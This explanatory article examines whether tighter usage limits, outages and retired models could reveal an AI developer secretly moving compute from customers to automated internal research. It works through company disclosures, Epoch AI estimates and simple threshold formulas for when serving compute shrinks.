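# Reduced service to customers as a sign that an AI developer is moving compute to internal research

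## What the sign is supposed to show

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use their computer chips both to serve customers and to do the research that leads to their next models. Chips are scarce, so using more of them for one purpose leaves fewer for the other. If AI systems came to do much of the research themselves, a developer might decide that its chips were worth more in research than in serving customers, and move some of them to research. Customers could then face tighter usage limits, slower answers, outages, higher prices, retired models or delayed products. Reduced service would then be a sign of a change that the company had not announced. However, a company with more customers than it can handle gets the same complaints.

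### Two uses for the same chips

Compute means the capacity of AI chips to do calculations, and also the chips themselves. Developers need it for training models and for inference, which means running the trained models to produce answers.

Serving compute is the compute an AI developer uses to answer requests from outside customers. For example, when a tenant asks a chatbot to rewrite a letter to a landlord, chips in a data centre run a trained model to generate the reply in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A few seconds later, the chips are free for someone else's request.

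Suppose an engineer at the developer asks an AI agent, a model that works through long tasks with tools such as a code editor, whether a new way of sorting training data would make models better at arithmetic. The agent writes the code, trains twenty small models on differently sorted data, compares their scores and writes up the result. Running the agent is internal inference, meaning inference for the developer's own staff and research agents. Training the twenty small models is an experiment. Both count as research compute, as do training the developer's large models and generating artificial training data. The research share is research compute divided by all the compute the developer uses.

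Agent jobs can be very large. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to produce a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents generated 130 billion tokens, equal to 260 million letters like the tenant's if each runs to 500 tokens. The difference in the number of chips needed is less certain, because a large model uses more compute per token than a small one.

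### The software-only intelligence explosion

Much of the reason to expect developers to favour research comes from a hypothesis called the software-only intelligence explosion. AI progress depends on chips and on software, which here covers algorithms, training methods and data. Under this hypothesis, AI systems become good enough at research to improve the software. Better software makes the systems more capable, they improve the software again, and progress accelerates without any new chips.

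The researcher Carl Shulman described this loop in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly research gets harder. Shulman guessed that each doubling of software efficiency takes 25 to 35 percent more effort than the last. If AI does the research, and each doubling also doubles the effective number of AI researchers, then the next doubling takes about 65 percent as long (1.3/2). Shulman took eight months as the current pace, so successive doublings would take 8, 5.2, 3.4 and 2.2 months, until the software neared the limit of what the chips allow. If each doubling took more than twice the effort of the last, the intervals would lengthen instead. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 percent that such an explosion would compress more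 than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten.

Shulman's argument about timing explains why existing chips would become more valuable for the developer's internal work. A better chip design helps only chips made afterwards, and the first of those take months to arrive. Better software can make every chip the developer already has more productive. During a fast software explosion, the developer therefore has a nearly fixed stock of chips, each of which can suddenly do more research.

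A developer could have good reason to move compute to internal research even if an intelligence explosion never came. The main objection to the explosion hypothesis is that ideas need testing and tests need compute, so a million AI researchers sharing one cluster of chips would spend much of their time waiting for it. If this is right, research compute would be scarcer and so more valuable. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expects compute for experiments to become the bottleneck as research labour is automated.

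Better software also increases what a chip can earn from customers, who will pay a good deal for a model that does a day of skilled work. The developer gains from moving chips to research only if their value there rises faster than their value in the market.

### Four claims in a chain

The movement of compute from customers to internal research will go by the name of diversion. To read reduced service as a sign of diversion driven by research automation, one has to accept four claims:

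1. Research automation raises the value of research compute to the developer.
2. The developer responds by moving chips from customers to research.
3. The move is large enough to reduce the service that customers get.
4. Outsiders can recognise the move as the cause.

Research automation is well under way. According to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February; "led" means agents did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

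These figures count activity, though, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that their link to research progress is uncertain. A developer running ten thousand agents on routine chores would have no reason to turn away paying customers. In August 2026, Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that people still chose the research goals and validated the results. In January 2026, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that some observers expected automation to bring rapid acceleration, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

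A developer has reasons both to move compute away from customers and to keep serving them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that income from selling access to models may come to look small beside the gains from using them internally. A company that went from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions could pull away from its rivals, in a market where the leader may take nearly everything. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. But customers help to pay for the chips. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that investors care a lot about user growth and revenue, and a developer that cuts service to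 its customers puts both at risk.

Reduced service can indicate that a developer is moving compute to internal research only if the move is large enough to affect customers and its effects can be told apart from those of other causes. Moving 2 percent of serving compute may cause no symptoms. Moving 30 percent may cause symptoms that look just like those of an ordinary shortage, in which customer demand exceeds serving compute and the research share has not risen.

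### From compute records to customer complaints

The direct way to detect diversion would be to look at the developer's own records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, one of which tracks how a company divides its compute among training, experiments, internal inference and outside customers. Chan and colleagues write that a shift towards internal inference, especially relative to customer use, could indicate more research automation. The comparison with customer use is meant to screen out growth, because a company that merely doubles in size will tend to double both, whereas automation should raise internal use faster. Chan and colleagues add that efficiency gains, market conditions and investors' demands can also change the ratio.

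Developers probably keep careful accounts of compute because it costs so much, but they have strong reasons to keep them private. Competitors could use the figures to learn how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. In 2024, many leading companies stopped publishing even the compute used for their main training runs. Their disclosures about automation are voluntary and sporadic, and each company picks its own measures. Even invited inspectors may learn little. In what Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent assessment to date, a planned check on the compute allocated to safety work was dropped partway through.

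Outsiders can keep a continuous record of a developer's services without its permission. Prices and usage limits are on public pages, any customer can time an answer, and a simple program can send the same request every few minutes for a year at little cost. This convenience is the only reason to watch services instead of the division of compute, which outsiders would much rather know. Chan and colleagues recommend that third parties try to estimate that division from public sources.

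Shulman described the idea behind this metric in 2023, before the metric existed, when he told Patel that AI systems would go where the returns were highest, and that the returns would at first be especially high in software research. Stix and colleagues warned in April 2025 that companies might "taper down external deployment" for competitive gain. Part of the motive they describe is unrelated to compute, since a company may hold back a model just to keep it from its rivals. They also discuss Safe Superintelligence, which has no customers whose service it could reduce and intends to offer no product before superintelligence.

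*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* suggests that outsiders would find it very hard to notice if a company had far more inference compute than its public models could account for. They would have to know how much compute each model needs and how heavily customers use it, and data centres for customers look much like data centres for internal agents. The company could also serve customers a small model trained on the outputs of a better one (distilled from it) and spend most of its chips on research without customers noticing. Good service is therefore weak evidence that a company is not diverting compute.

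The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes that if automated AI research crosses a set risk threshold, policy should encourage companies to shift resources from that research to other uses, such as inference and new applications.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Reduced service can mean that the developer delivers fewer or worse answers than before. It can also mean that the developer delivers more than before but demand grows faster, so each customer gets less than they want. Because developers are adding compute so quickly, diverting it to internal research can easily cause the second without the first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If a developer whose compute budget tripled halved the fraction it spent on customers, its spending on them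 would still rise by half. If demand also tripled, it would spend half as much on each request as a year earlier.

Dean's forecast for a leading AI company shows the same thing over a longer period. The table measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column multiplies Dean's totals by the customers' share.

| Period | Total compute (H100-equivalents) | Share for research experiments | Share for customers | Serving compute |
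|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | 4% | 33% | about 80,000 |
| 2025 | 1 million | 5% | 30% | 300,000 |
| 2026 | 4 million | 6% | 28% | 1.1 million |
| Early 2027 | 7 million | 14% | 20% | 1.4 million |
| Mid-2027 | 9 million | 21% | 19% | 1.7 million |
| Third quarter of 2027 | 12 million | 28% | 18% | 2.2 million |
| Late 2027 | 15 million | 35% | 13% | 2.0 million |

In Dean's forecast, the customers' share of compute falls by more than half, but the compute used to serve them grows more than twentyfold. That compute drops only in the final quarter, by about 10 percent, when the imagined company is racing its rivals. Dean labels this part of the forecast a best guess, so the figures illustrate a pattern but are poor evidence of what any company has done. Tracking internal inference alone would miss most of the growth in research compute, which comes from experiments. Running the research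 agents never takes more than 6 percent of the total. Customers are affected the same way whether the chips run agents or experiments.

Service to customers can grow even as the compute used to provide it shrinks. If better software lets each chip produce twice as many answers, a developer can take away 10 percent of the chips and still deliver 80 percent more answers. The progress that gives a developer a motive to divert compute would therefore also help hide the diversion.

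A fall in the total number of answers a developer produces would be more telling, because growth in demand can overload a service but doesn't on its own give the developer a reason to produce fewer answers in total. Outsiders seldom see that total. A customer whose weekly limit has halved knows how much the developer will now give one account, but would also need to know how many accounts there are and how heavily people use them to work out whether the total rose or fell.

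## How a developer moves chips between customers and research

A developer that wants more compute usually has to wait for it. In Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a transcript of a podcast interview from May 2026, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that a company that buys too much compute goes out of business, and one that buys too little can't serve its customers or stay at the frontier. Nobody can order a gigawatt of chips for next week, so Anthropic plans for a wide range of possible demand over the next one to two years. If demand exceeds the plan, the company has to divide chips it ordered for a smaller business.

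### From contract to schedule

OpenAI mostly rents its chips from cloud companies under long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so it keeps them for several years. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, gets a share of Google's chips. Google uses others for its search engine and rents some to outside companies, including Anthropic. The total number of chips available to OpenAI or Google DeepMind in any given month is nearly fixed.

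The developer then divides the total into budgets. Anthropic has one for developing models, one for its own staff's use of them and one for customers. The podcast episode page for Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026) mentions daily meetings about how to divide compute. Rao said that Anthropic will not go below a minimum for model development, even if that makes customers harder to serve. Above the minimum, each team explains what it would do with more compute, and the group compares the likely returns.

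After a developer sets aside compute for research, it has to divide that compute among projects. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained that he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet every one or two months, and projects get compute according to their rank. Chen said that exploratory research gets more compute than training the finished models does. He also said that staff get very creative about making backroom deals for chips.

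Large training runs need many chips at once, so planners reserve a block for them well ahead. Smaller projects get what remains, which can shrink with little warning. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, according to an article Advisor Perspectives republished in May 2026. Some people gave up their work as a result.

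Scheduling software usually assigns the chips that nobody has reserved. Each job has a priority, and when a more important job arrives, the software can pause a less important one, save its progress and restart it later. Google Brain, a lab that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, had an internal market instead. Researchers received credits to buy chips at a price that changed with demand, and some pooled their credits so that one person could use another's overnight.

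### Which work can swap places

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model. Each does part of the calculation, and every few seconds they have to exchange results before any can continue, so one slow connection can delay them all. The chips therefore need very fast links to one another, and adding a thousand more from a serving cluster in another city may not help at all. They also need to stay together for weeks, and removing a thousand during the run may mean stopping it, rearranging the work and restarting from a saved copy.

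Serving is much more flexible, because each copy of a model runs on a single server or a small group of servers, and a popular model runs as many independent copies. To free up a copy's servers, the developer stops sending it new requests, lets it finish the answers it has begun and loads something else onto the servers. Small experiments are nearly as flexible. The twenty small models that the engineer's agent trained on differently sorted data could each run on a server that used to serve customers, and the experiment could wait until the next day if customers needed the server back.

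A developer can most easily move chips from customers to research by using them for research agents, because agents also run on inference. When an agent needs a model to write some code, the request can go to the same server and model that were just writing code for a customer. The developer only has to change whose requests go first, without moving or rewiring anything. If the agents use an unreleased model, the servers have to load it, but that is still much less work than assembling a training cluster.

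Rao said that if Anthropic stopped its employees from using its models, the compute they use could bring in billions of dollars of revenue. The company lets them use it because it expects them to develop better models faster. Research agents could also use much more compute than they do now. Chan and colleagues note that copies of an automated researcher can run in parallel as long as there is compute for them, whereas a human workforce takes years to grow.

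Part of training now depends on inference too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference, and Rao described the whole method as basically "inference within a sandbox with a reward function". The servers need updated copies of the model as it learns, so they can't run as independently as servers answering customers, but they can use the same hardware. Generating artificial training data is simpler because the model doesn't have to change along the way.

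However, the easiest form of diversion may be fairly small, because Dean forecasts that experiments will need far more compute than the agents themselves. Small experiments can run on chips that used to serve customers, but if the agents' best ideas need testing at large scale, the developer needs big connected clusters, which it can't assemble by changing the order of a queue.

A developer can run some research without reducing service to customers, because demand varies over the day. According to a DeepSeek text reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, the Chinese developer uses all its inference servers for customers during the day and moves some to research and training at night, when demand is lower. AI agents suit this arrangement because most of their work can wait until night. A developer with hours of low demand can therefore raise the share of compute it uses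 for research for a while before any customer notices. A company with customers on every continent probably has fewer such hours.

### What slows a transfer

Chips of different makes need different software. Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI thinks Trainium2 chips plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, measured by power. Rao said that Anthropic can use all three kinds for both research and customers, but that this took years of work on its own software. A company that had not done this work might have idle chips of one kind while customers waited for another.

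Once the software exists, moving a particular model to a new type of chip is much quicker. Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, write that it typically takes days, though it can take longer than with Nvidia's chips. They consider Trainium attractive for inference and for reinforcement learning. If they're right, a large part of Anthropic's fleet suits both serving customers and reinforcement learning, the kind of research that most resembles inference.

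The network between the chips is harder to change than the software. A developer can split a training cluster into hundreds of separate servers and use them for customers, though this wastes the expensive links between them. Turning scattered serving sites into one training cluster would take new cables and switches, or a new building. It is therefore easier for a developer to move chips from large training runs to customers than the other way around.

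Cloud contracts affect the cost of moving chips from customers to research more than whether a developer can move them. Ontiveros and colleagues describe five-year "take-or-pay" deals, in which the renter pays whether or not it uses the chips. Under such a deal, a developer that turns customers away saves nothing on its chip bill and loses income that was helping to pay it. A company with plenty of investors' money can do this for longer than one that relies on current subscription income.

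Contracts further limit where a developer can cut service, because they often guarantee business customers a set amount of capacity or a minimum level of reliability. When OpenAI was short of chips after launching GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman said it would prioritise API demand up to the capacity it had already allocated and the commitments it had made, VentureBeat reported. OpenAI had room for about 30 percent more API growth, and new customers beyond that might have to wait. If the company were diverting compute to research, it would probably protect the same contracts, so the first to notice would be people on free plans, subscribers whose terms allow the limits to change, and businesses trying to sign up.

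Some of the compute that serves a developer's models may not be available for its research. Customers can buy Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, a service that Amazon runs in its own data centres, and through similar services from Google and Microsoft. Amazon bills the customer, but Anthropic is legally the seller. Anthropic counts the full price as its revenue and pays Amazon a fee for the infrastructure and a share of the revenue. Ontiveros and colleagues explain that this arrangement gives a developer extra capacity without an expensive multi-year contract, though the developer pays more for what it uses. Epoch AI notes that the developer may also be unable to move this compute to research.

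Epoch AI estimates that cloud-hosted copies of Anthropic's models took roughly 10 percent of the company's compute in 2025. Its high estimate of the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models is about a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. A developer could cut service on its own website while these copies ran as before, so they are a useful comparison group. But they aren't fully separate from the developer's own compute. Amazon also rents chips to Anthropic directly, and a chip that Anthropic is using for research can't also serve customers of Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. A developer that wanted more research compute could ask for a different mix of rented chips and hosting in its next contract.

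### The transfers that companies have described

In the clearest public example of a transfer, OpenAI moved compute from research to customers. In March 2025, the company launched a new image generator in ChatGPT, and people used it to redraw their photographs in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. ChatGPT gained a million users in under an hour. "Our GPUs are melting," Altman wrote, announcing temporary limits, and said free users would soon get three images a day (Fortune, 2025). In May, Altman said OpenAI had also borrowed compute from research and slowed some features (Okemwa, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect*).

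Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the same account in a video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. He said OpenAI made "very painful decisions to take a bunch of compute from research", and that this was "really sacrificing the future for the present". Customers were facing tighter limits while research's share of compute had presumably fallen. Anyone who took those limits as a sign that compute was moving to research would have had the direction backwards.

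Neither executive said how many chips moved or when the researchers got them back. Both were making a case for more data centres, and Gizmodo's writer took the video partly as an excuse for falling behind Google. This is a reason to doubt how painful the decisions were, but both men said the transfer took place.

By April 2026, the shortage was affecting which products OpenAI offered. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Alex Kantrowitz that the company didn't have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. It had dropped video generation, though it was continuing research on the Sora video models for use in robotics. He said that allocating compute was becoming more painful. The customers who lost the video service couldn't have told whether its chips went to research or to other customers.

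Current and former Google employees told Bloomberg that researchers sometimes felt they were losing compute to paying customers, while Google's search and cloud businesses also competed for the chips. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher outside the company, said that "every TPU has three suitors". In the summer of 2025, Dai found that neither Google's Gemini model nor its rivals could tell from a photograph who was ahead in a board game. He wanted to build a model that understood images better, but concluded that he would never get enough compute for it inside Google, and left to found a company.

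The employees' complaints don't establish that Google's research share fell. Much of what they describe is competition within research, where experimental projects lost chips to Gemini. The run that stopped other projects in 2024 also used research compute. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said the company's leaders make sure DeepMind gets what it needs to build cutting-edge models. Several of the people quoted had left to start companies, and they may remember the queues more vividly than people who stayed and got chips. One of them, Anna Goldie, said Google offered her more compute to stay, so it evidently could provide more to someone it wanted to keep.

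Still, customers had a strong claim on Google's chips, because its cloud business had signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future work, nearly double the figure a quarter earlier. Pichai said that the company was short of compute in the near term. Researchers with unproven ideas were therefore competing for chips with customers who had already agreed to pay.

Anthropic's minimum for model development is the closest of these policies to putting research ahead of customers. But protecting the chips that research already has doesn't by itself raise research's share. If customer demand doubles while research keeps the same chips, customers bear the whole shortage and research's share of the chips stays the same. Customers would be right to think that the company had put research first, even though it hadn't moved any more compute there.

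### Whether the budgets are fixed

Diverting compute from customers to research would be hard if the two budgets barely traded against each other. Lennart Heim, who studies AI compute, has said that selling AI intensifies the competition for chips inside a company, because more compute for research leaves less for customers. He wondered whether developers run experiments at night, when fewer people use ChatGPT. In a comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk, a reader replied that research doesn't trade against inference "so elastically". The reader wrote that each research team has a budget decided in advance and queues enough experiments to use nearly all of it.

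This is probably accurate for an ordinary week. Researchers can't plan an experiment if they might lose the chips partway through, and a large training run can't grow and shrink with the number of users. But the allocations change over longer periods. OpenAI ranks its projects again every month or two, and Rao said that Anthropic can adjust its allocation "on a relatively short time horizon". OpenAI's image launch shows that a company will take chips set aside for research when it badly wants them. DeepSeek changes the split between customers and research every night.

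The full queue that the reader describes also increases competition for chips between research and customers. A research team that is using all of its chips would have to run fewer experiments if it gave some to customers. Because it has more experiments waiting, it could immediately use any chips taken from customers.

The reader also argues that a developer may have little motive to move chips from customers to research. On this view, research is short of both compute and good ideas, and AI agents doing research are unlikely in the near future to have better ideas than the average human researcher. Giving them a customer's chips would then produce more experiments of ordinary quality, which might well be worth less than what the customer pays. This argument depends on how good the agents become, which a developer can see long before outsiders can.

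A developer also has less reason to move chips suddenly to research than to customers. A viral launch uses up serving capacity overnight, while the benefit of extra research usually arrives months later. A developer that wanted to favour research could leave alone the chips that already serve customers and give research most of the new ones. In August 2025, Altman expected OpenAI's fleet to roughly double in five months. At that rate, where a developer puts its new chips soon matters more than how it divides the old ones.

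Suppose a developer has a million chips, with 600,000 serving customers and 400,000 doing research. It then adds 500,000 chips and assigns them all to research, which raises the research share from 40 to 60 percent. This counts as diversion, because customers would have received 300,000 of the new chips under the old division. If demand grows by half in the same period and the software becomes no more efficient, each request gets a third less compute, even though the developer has taken no chips away from customers.

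## How large the research share is and how far it must rise before service shrinks

The developer that gave research all 500,000 of its new chips raised its research share from 40 to 60 percent and still had 600,000 chips for customers, the same as before. At 61 percent, customers would have had slightly fewer. Calculating this threshold for a real company requires its initial research share and the growth of its total compute. Outsiders have to estimate the research share from leaked spending figures and financial filings.

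### OpenAI's split in 2024 and 2025

The most detailed public estimate covers OpenAI in 2024. The research group Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI was spending $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of spending that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it put the full cost of the research compute OpenAI used in 2024 at $2 billion. It then added training and research together, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them, and got about $5 billion for research and development, or 74 percent of a total of $6.8 billion.

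The guess about the accounting period has little effect on the research share, which was 77 percent if OpenAI spread the cost over three years and 69 percent if it didn't spread the cost at all. A bigger weakness is that the figures come from documents OpenAI gave to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Inference costs of $1.8 billion would leave a plausible margin of about 50 percent, and OpenAI must have spent far more than $4 billion in total because it had heavy losses.

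In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that 9.6 percent of the $5 billion paid for the final training of models that OpenAI released. They put the share at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their research compute before listing their shares. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Small experiments and data generation can run on serving hardware, so the companies could probably switch a good part of this compute between research and serving.

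Epoch AI concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference. OpenAI's cloud spending rose to $16.3 billion that year, so each half would have cost about $8 billion. Research spending grew by more than 50% even though research's share of compute fell.

OpenAI's accounts suggest a higher share. According to TechSpot, documents obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron show that the company's research and development costs were $19.18 billion in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, one of its main suppliers of compute. If all of that $10.59 billion paid for compute, and the $16.3 billion figure for total compute spending is right, research took at least 65 percent. But the two figures come from different documents, and OpenAI may have paid Microsoft for other things too. The share for 2025 was probably between half and two-thirds.

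### What company accounts leave out

The research share of OpenAI's compute can't be read directly from its accounts, because much of the $19.18 billion recorded for research and development must have gone to something else, presumably mostly pay. That sum and the $7.5 billion recorded as cost of revenue, meaning the direct cost of providing what OpenAI sells, add up to $26.7 billion, about $10 billion more than the company's reported spending on compute. Treating the first figure as research compute and the second as serving compute would give a research share of 72 percent, which also differs from the earlier estimates.

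Free users can make the serving figure too low. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 50 million subscribe. A company can count the cost of serving the rest as cost of revenue or, because free use attracts subscribers, as marketing. OpenAI's sales and marketing costs rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025. If part of that increase was inference for free users, the cost of revenue understates how much compute went to customers. Inference for staff can also fall under several categories. A company would normally count a model's help with training code as a research cost and its help with a sales email as a sales cost.

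Two companies can count the same kind of request differently. Anthropic's compute bill includes the cost of serving customers who use Claude through Amazon. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's bill leaves out customers who used its models through Microsoft, because until 2026 OpenAI recorded only its 20 percent share of that revenue and paid for none of the compute. If Microsoft's inference compute is a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet, which is Epoch AI's high estimate, counting it as serving compute would lower a research share of 50 percent to 40 percent.

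Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave outsiders their first official figures for the company. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the cost of revenue was $2.4 billion and research and development cost $9.7 billion. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as spending on computing and infrastructure, but it is more than the company's entire compute and infrastructure expense, so at least $750 million of it must have paid for other things.

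None of these lines separates compute for research from compute for customers, but together they allow a rough estimate. If the whole cost of revenue was compute, paying customers accounted for 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending and everything else for 73 percent. Kahn also reports that the cost of revenue had grown by 135 percent in a year, so it was about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. On the same assumption, everything else accounted for 56 percent of compute spending in that earlier period.

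Anthropic's research share may therefore have risen by as much as 17 percentage points in a year, while its agents were taking over more of its research. But it may have risen by much less. If Anthropic records $1 billion of inference for free users outside the cost of revenue, its research share in 2026 was about 62 percent, and a change in how it sorts its costs could account for some of the remaining rise. The calculation is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training.

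Even if the full 17-point shift is real, Anthropic spent 2.35 times as much on compute for paying customers as it had a year earlier. This is because its total compute spending nearly quadrupled, while the share spent on those customers fell by almost two-fifths.

Anthropic's compute spending has continued to grow, and between the second and third quarters of 2026 it grew faster than revenue. Compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion, the third-quarter figure given in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue per dollar of compute, which Anthropic tracks, rose from $0.69 at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in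 the second quarter. It fell to about $1.70 in the third.

Revenue per dollar of compute would fall if Anthropic gave more of its chips to research, which earns nothing right away. It would also fall if new chips arrived before there were customers to use them, or if sales were disappointing. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI that quarter.

### When serving compute shrinks

Suppose a developer's total compute grows by a factor G while its research share moves from s to s′. Customers used to have a fraction 1 − s of the old total. They now have a fraction 1 − s′ of a total that is G times as large. Serving compute has therefore changed by a factor of

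G × (1 − s′) / (1 − s)

Customers have less compute than before only if this is below 1, which means that

s′ > 1 − (1 − s) / G

If a developer's total compute triples, customers lose compute only if their share falls to less than a third of what it was. A developer that starts with an even split between research and customers would have to raise its research share above 83 percent before customers had less compute than they started with.

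A developer's compute could realistically triple in a year. OpenAI's fleet, which the company measures by the electrical power it uses, grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 by the end of that year would mean growing 2.5-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

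Service starts to shrink at a much lower research share when the share rises quickly, because total compute has had less time to grow. The table assumes a developer whose compute grows at a steady rate and triples every year. The 73 percent column starts from the higher reading of Anthropic's accounts.

| Time in which the research share rises | Growth in total compute (G) | Threshold if research starts at 50% | Threshold if research starts at 73% |
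|---|---|---|---|
| No new chips | 1.00 | 50% | 73% |
| One month | 1.10 | 54% | 75% |
| Three months | 1.32 | 62% | 79% |
| Six months | 1.73 | 71% | 84% |
| One year | 3.00 | 83% | 91% |

With no new chips, any increase in the research share takes compute from customers. Fleets grow in steps, because new capacity arrives when a data centre opens or a contract begins. Forlini reports that Anthropic has $417 billion of compute deals that start at various times in 2026 and 2027, and further capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Between two start dates, a developer might have roughly the same number of chips for several weeks. If it moved some of them from serving to research then, customers would be affected immediately, even though serving compute would still grow over the whole year.

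The same transfer also hurts customers more when research already has most of the compute. Moving 5 percent of all chips from customers to research takes away a tenth of the serving compute if the split was even, and almost a fifth if research already had 73 percent.

In Dean's forecast of a leading AI company, serving compute does not drop until late 2027. In a single quarter, total compute grows 25 percent, from 12 million to 15 million H100-equivalents, so the customers' share could fall from 18 percent to 14.4 percent without any loss of serving compute, but it falls to 13 percent.

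Serving compute can also shrink without making service worse. Tully puts Anthropic's long-term compute contracts at $630 billion and writes that the company can't cancel 70 percent of them. Kahn points out that its customers, however, can often reduce their use or leave with little notice. If many of them left, Anthropic would have idle chips it was still paying for, and research would be an obvious use for them. The research share would then rise as serving compute fell, without the remaining customers noticing any change.

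### When a shortage gets worse

Whether customers notice a change depends on how many requests they make and how much compute each one takes. Let E be the growth in serving efficiency, meaning the number of requests the developer can answer with a given amount of compute. Let D be the growth in demand, meaning the number of requests customers would make if nothing limited them. The developer can now answer

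G × E × (1 − s′) / (1 − s)

times as many requests as before. If D is larger than this, the shortage gets worse.

Suppose a developer could just meet demand a year ago. Since then, its compute has tripled (G = 3), each chip answers 1.5 times as many requests (E = 1.5), and its research share has stayed at 50 percent. It can now answer 4.5 times as many requests. If customers want to make five times as many (D = 5), one request in ten goes unanswered, or everyone gets a tenth less than they want, even though the developer has not diverted any compute to research. To meet demand, it would have to lower its research share to 44 percent.

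If the same developer had instead raised its research share to 60 percent, it could answer only 3.6 times as many requests as the year before, and 28 percent of demand would go unmet. Diverting compute to research would be the main cause of this shortage, even though the compute serving customers would have grown to 2.4 times the previous year's amount.

Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of E. Between 2025 and 2026, the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their capacity measured in 8-bit calculations grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of nominal compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work. A developer may do better by improving its software or serving a smaller model, but E can fall below 1 if it moves its customers to a larger model that writes long chains of reasoning before each answer.

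Demand is harder to measure, because a request that a customer never makes leaves no record. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that worldwide demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If they are right, many developers would face shortages even if their research shares stayed the same.

Revenue can be a badly misleading substitute for demand because it leaves out free users and anyone who stopped at a usage limit, and it depends on prices. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue roughly tripled, from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. If demand had also only tripled, while compute tripled and efficiency rose 1.8-fold, OpenAI could have raised its research share from 50 percent to about 70 percent without causing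 a shortage.

Revenue and compute can grow at very different rates. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, but its cost of revenue was only 2.35 times as high, so each dollar spent on serving brought in about six times as much revenue. More efficient serving, higher-priced models and chips that spent less time idle could each explain part of this. Revenue alone is therefore not enough to work out how many more requests Anthropic was answering, let alone how many more its customers wanted to make.

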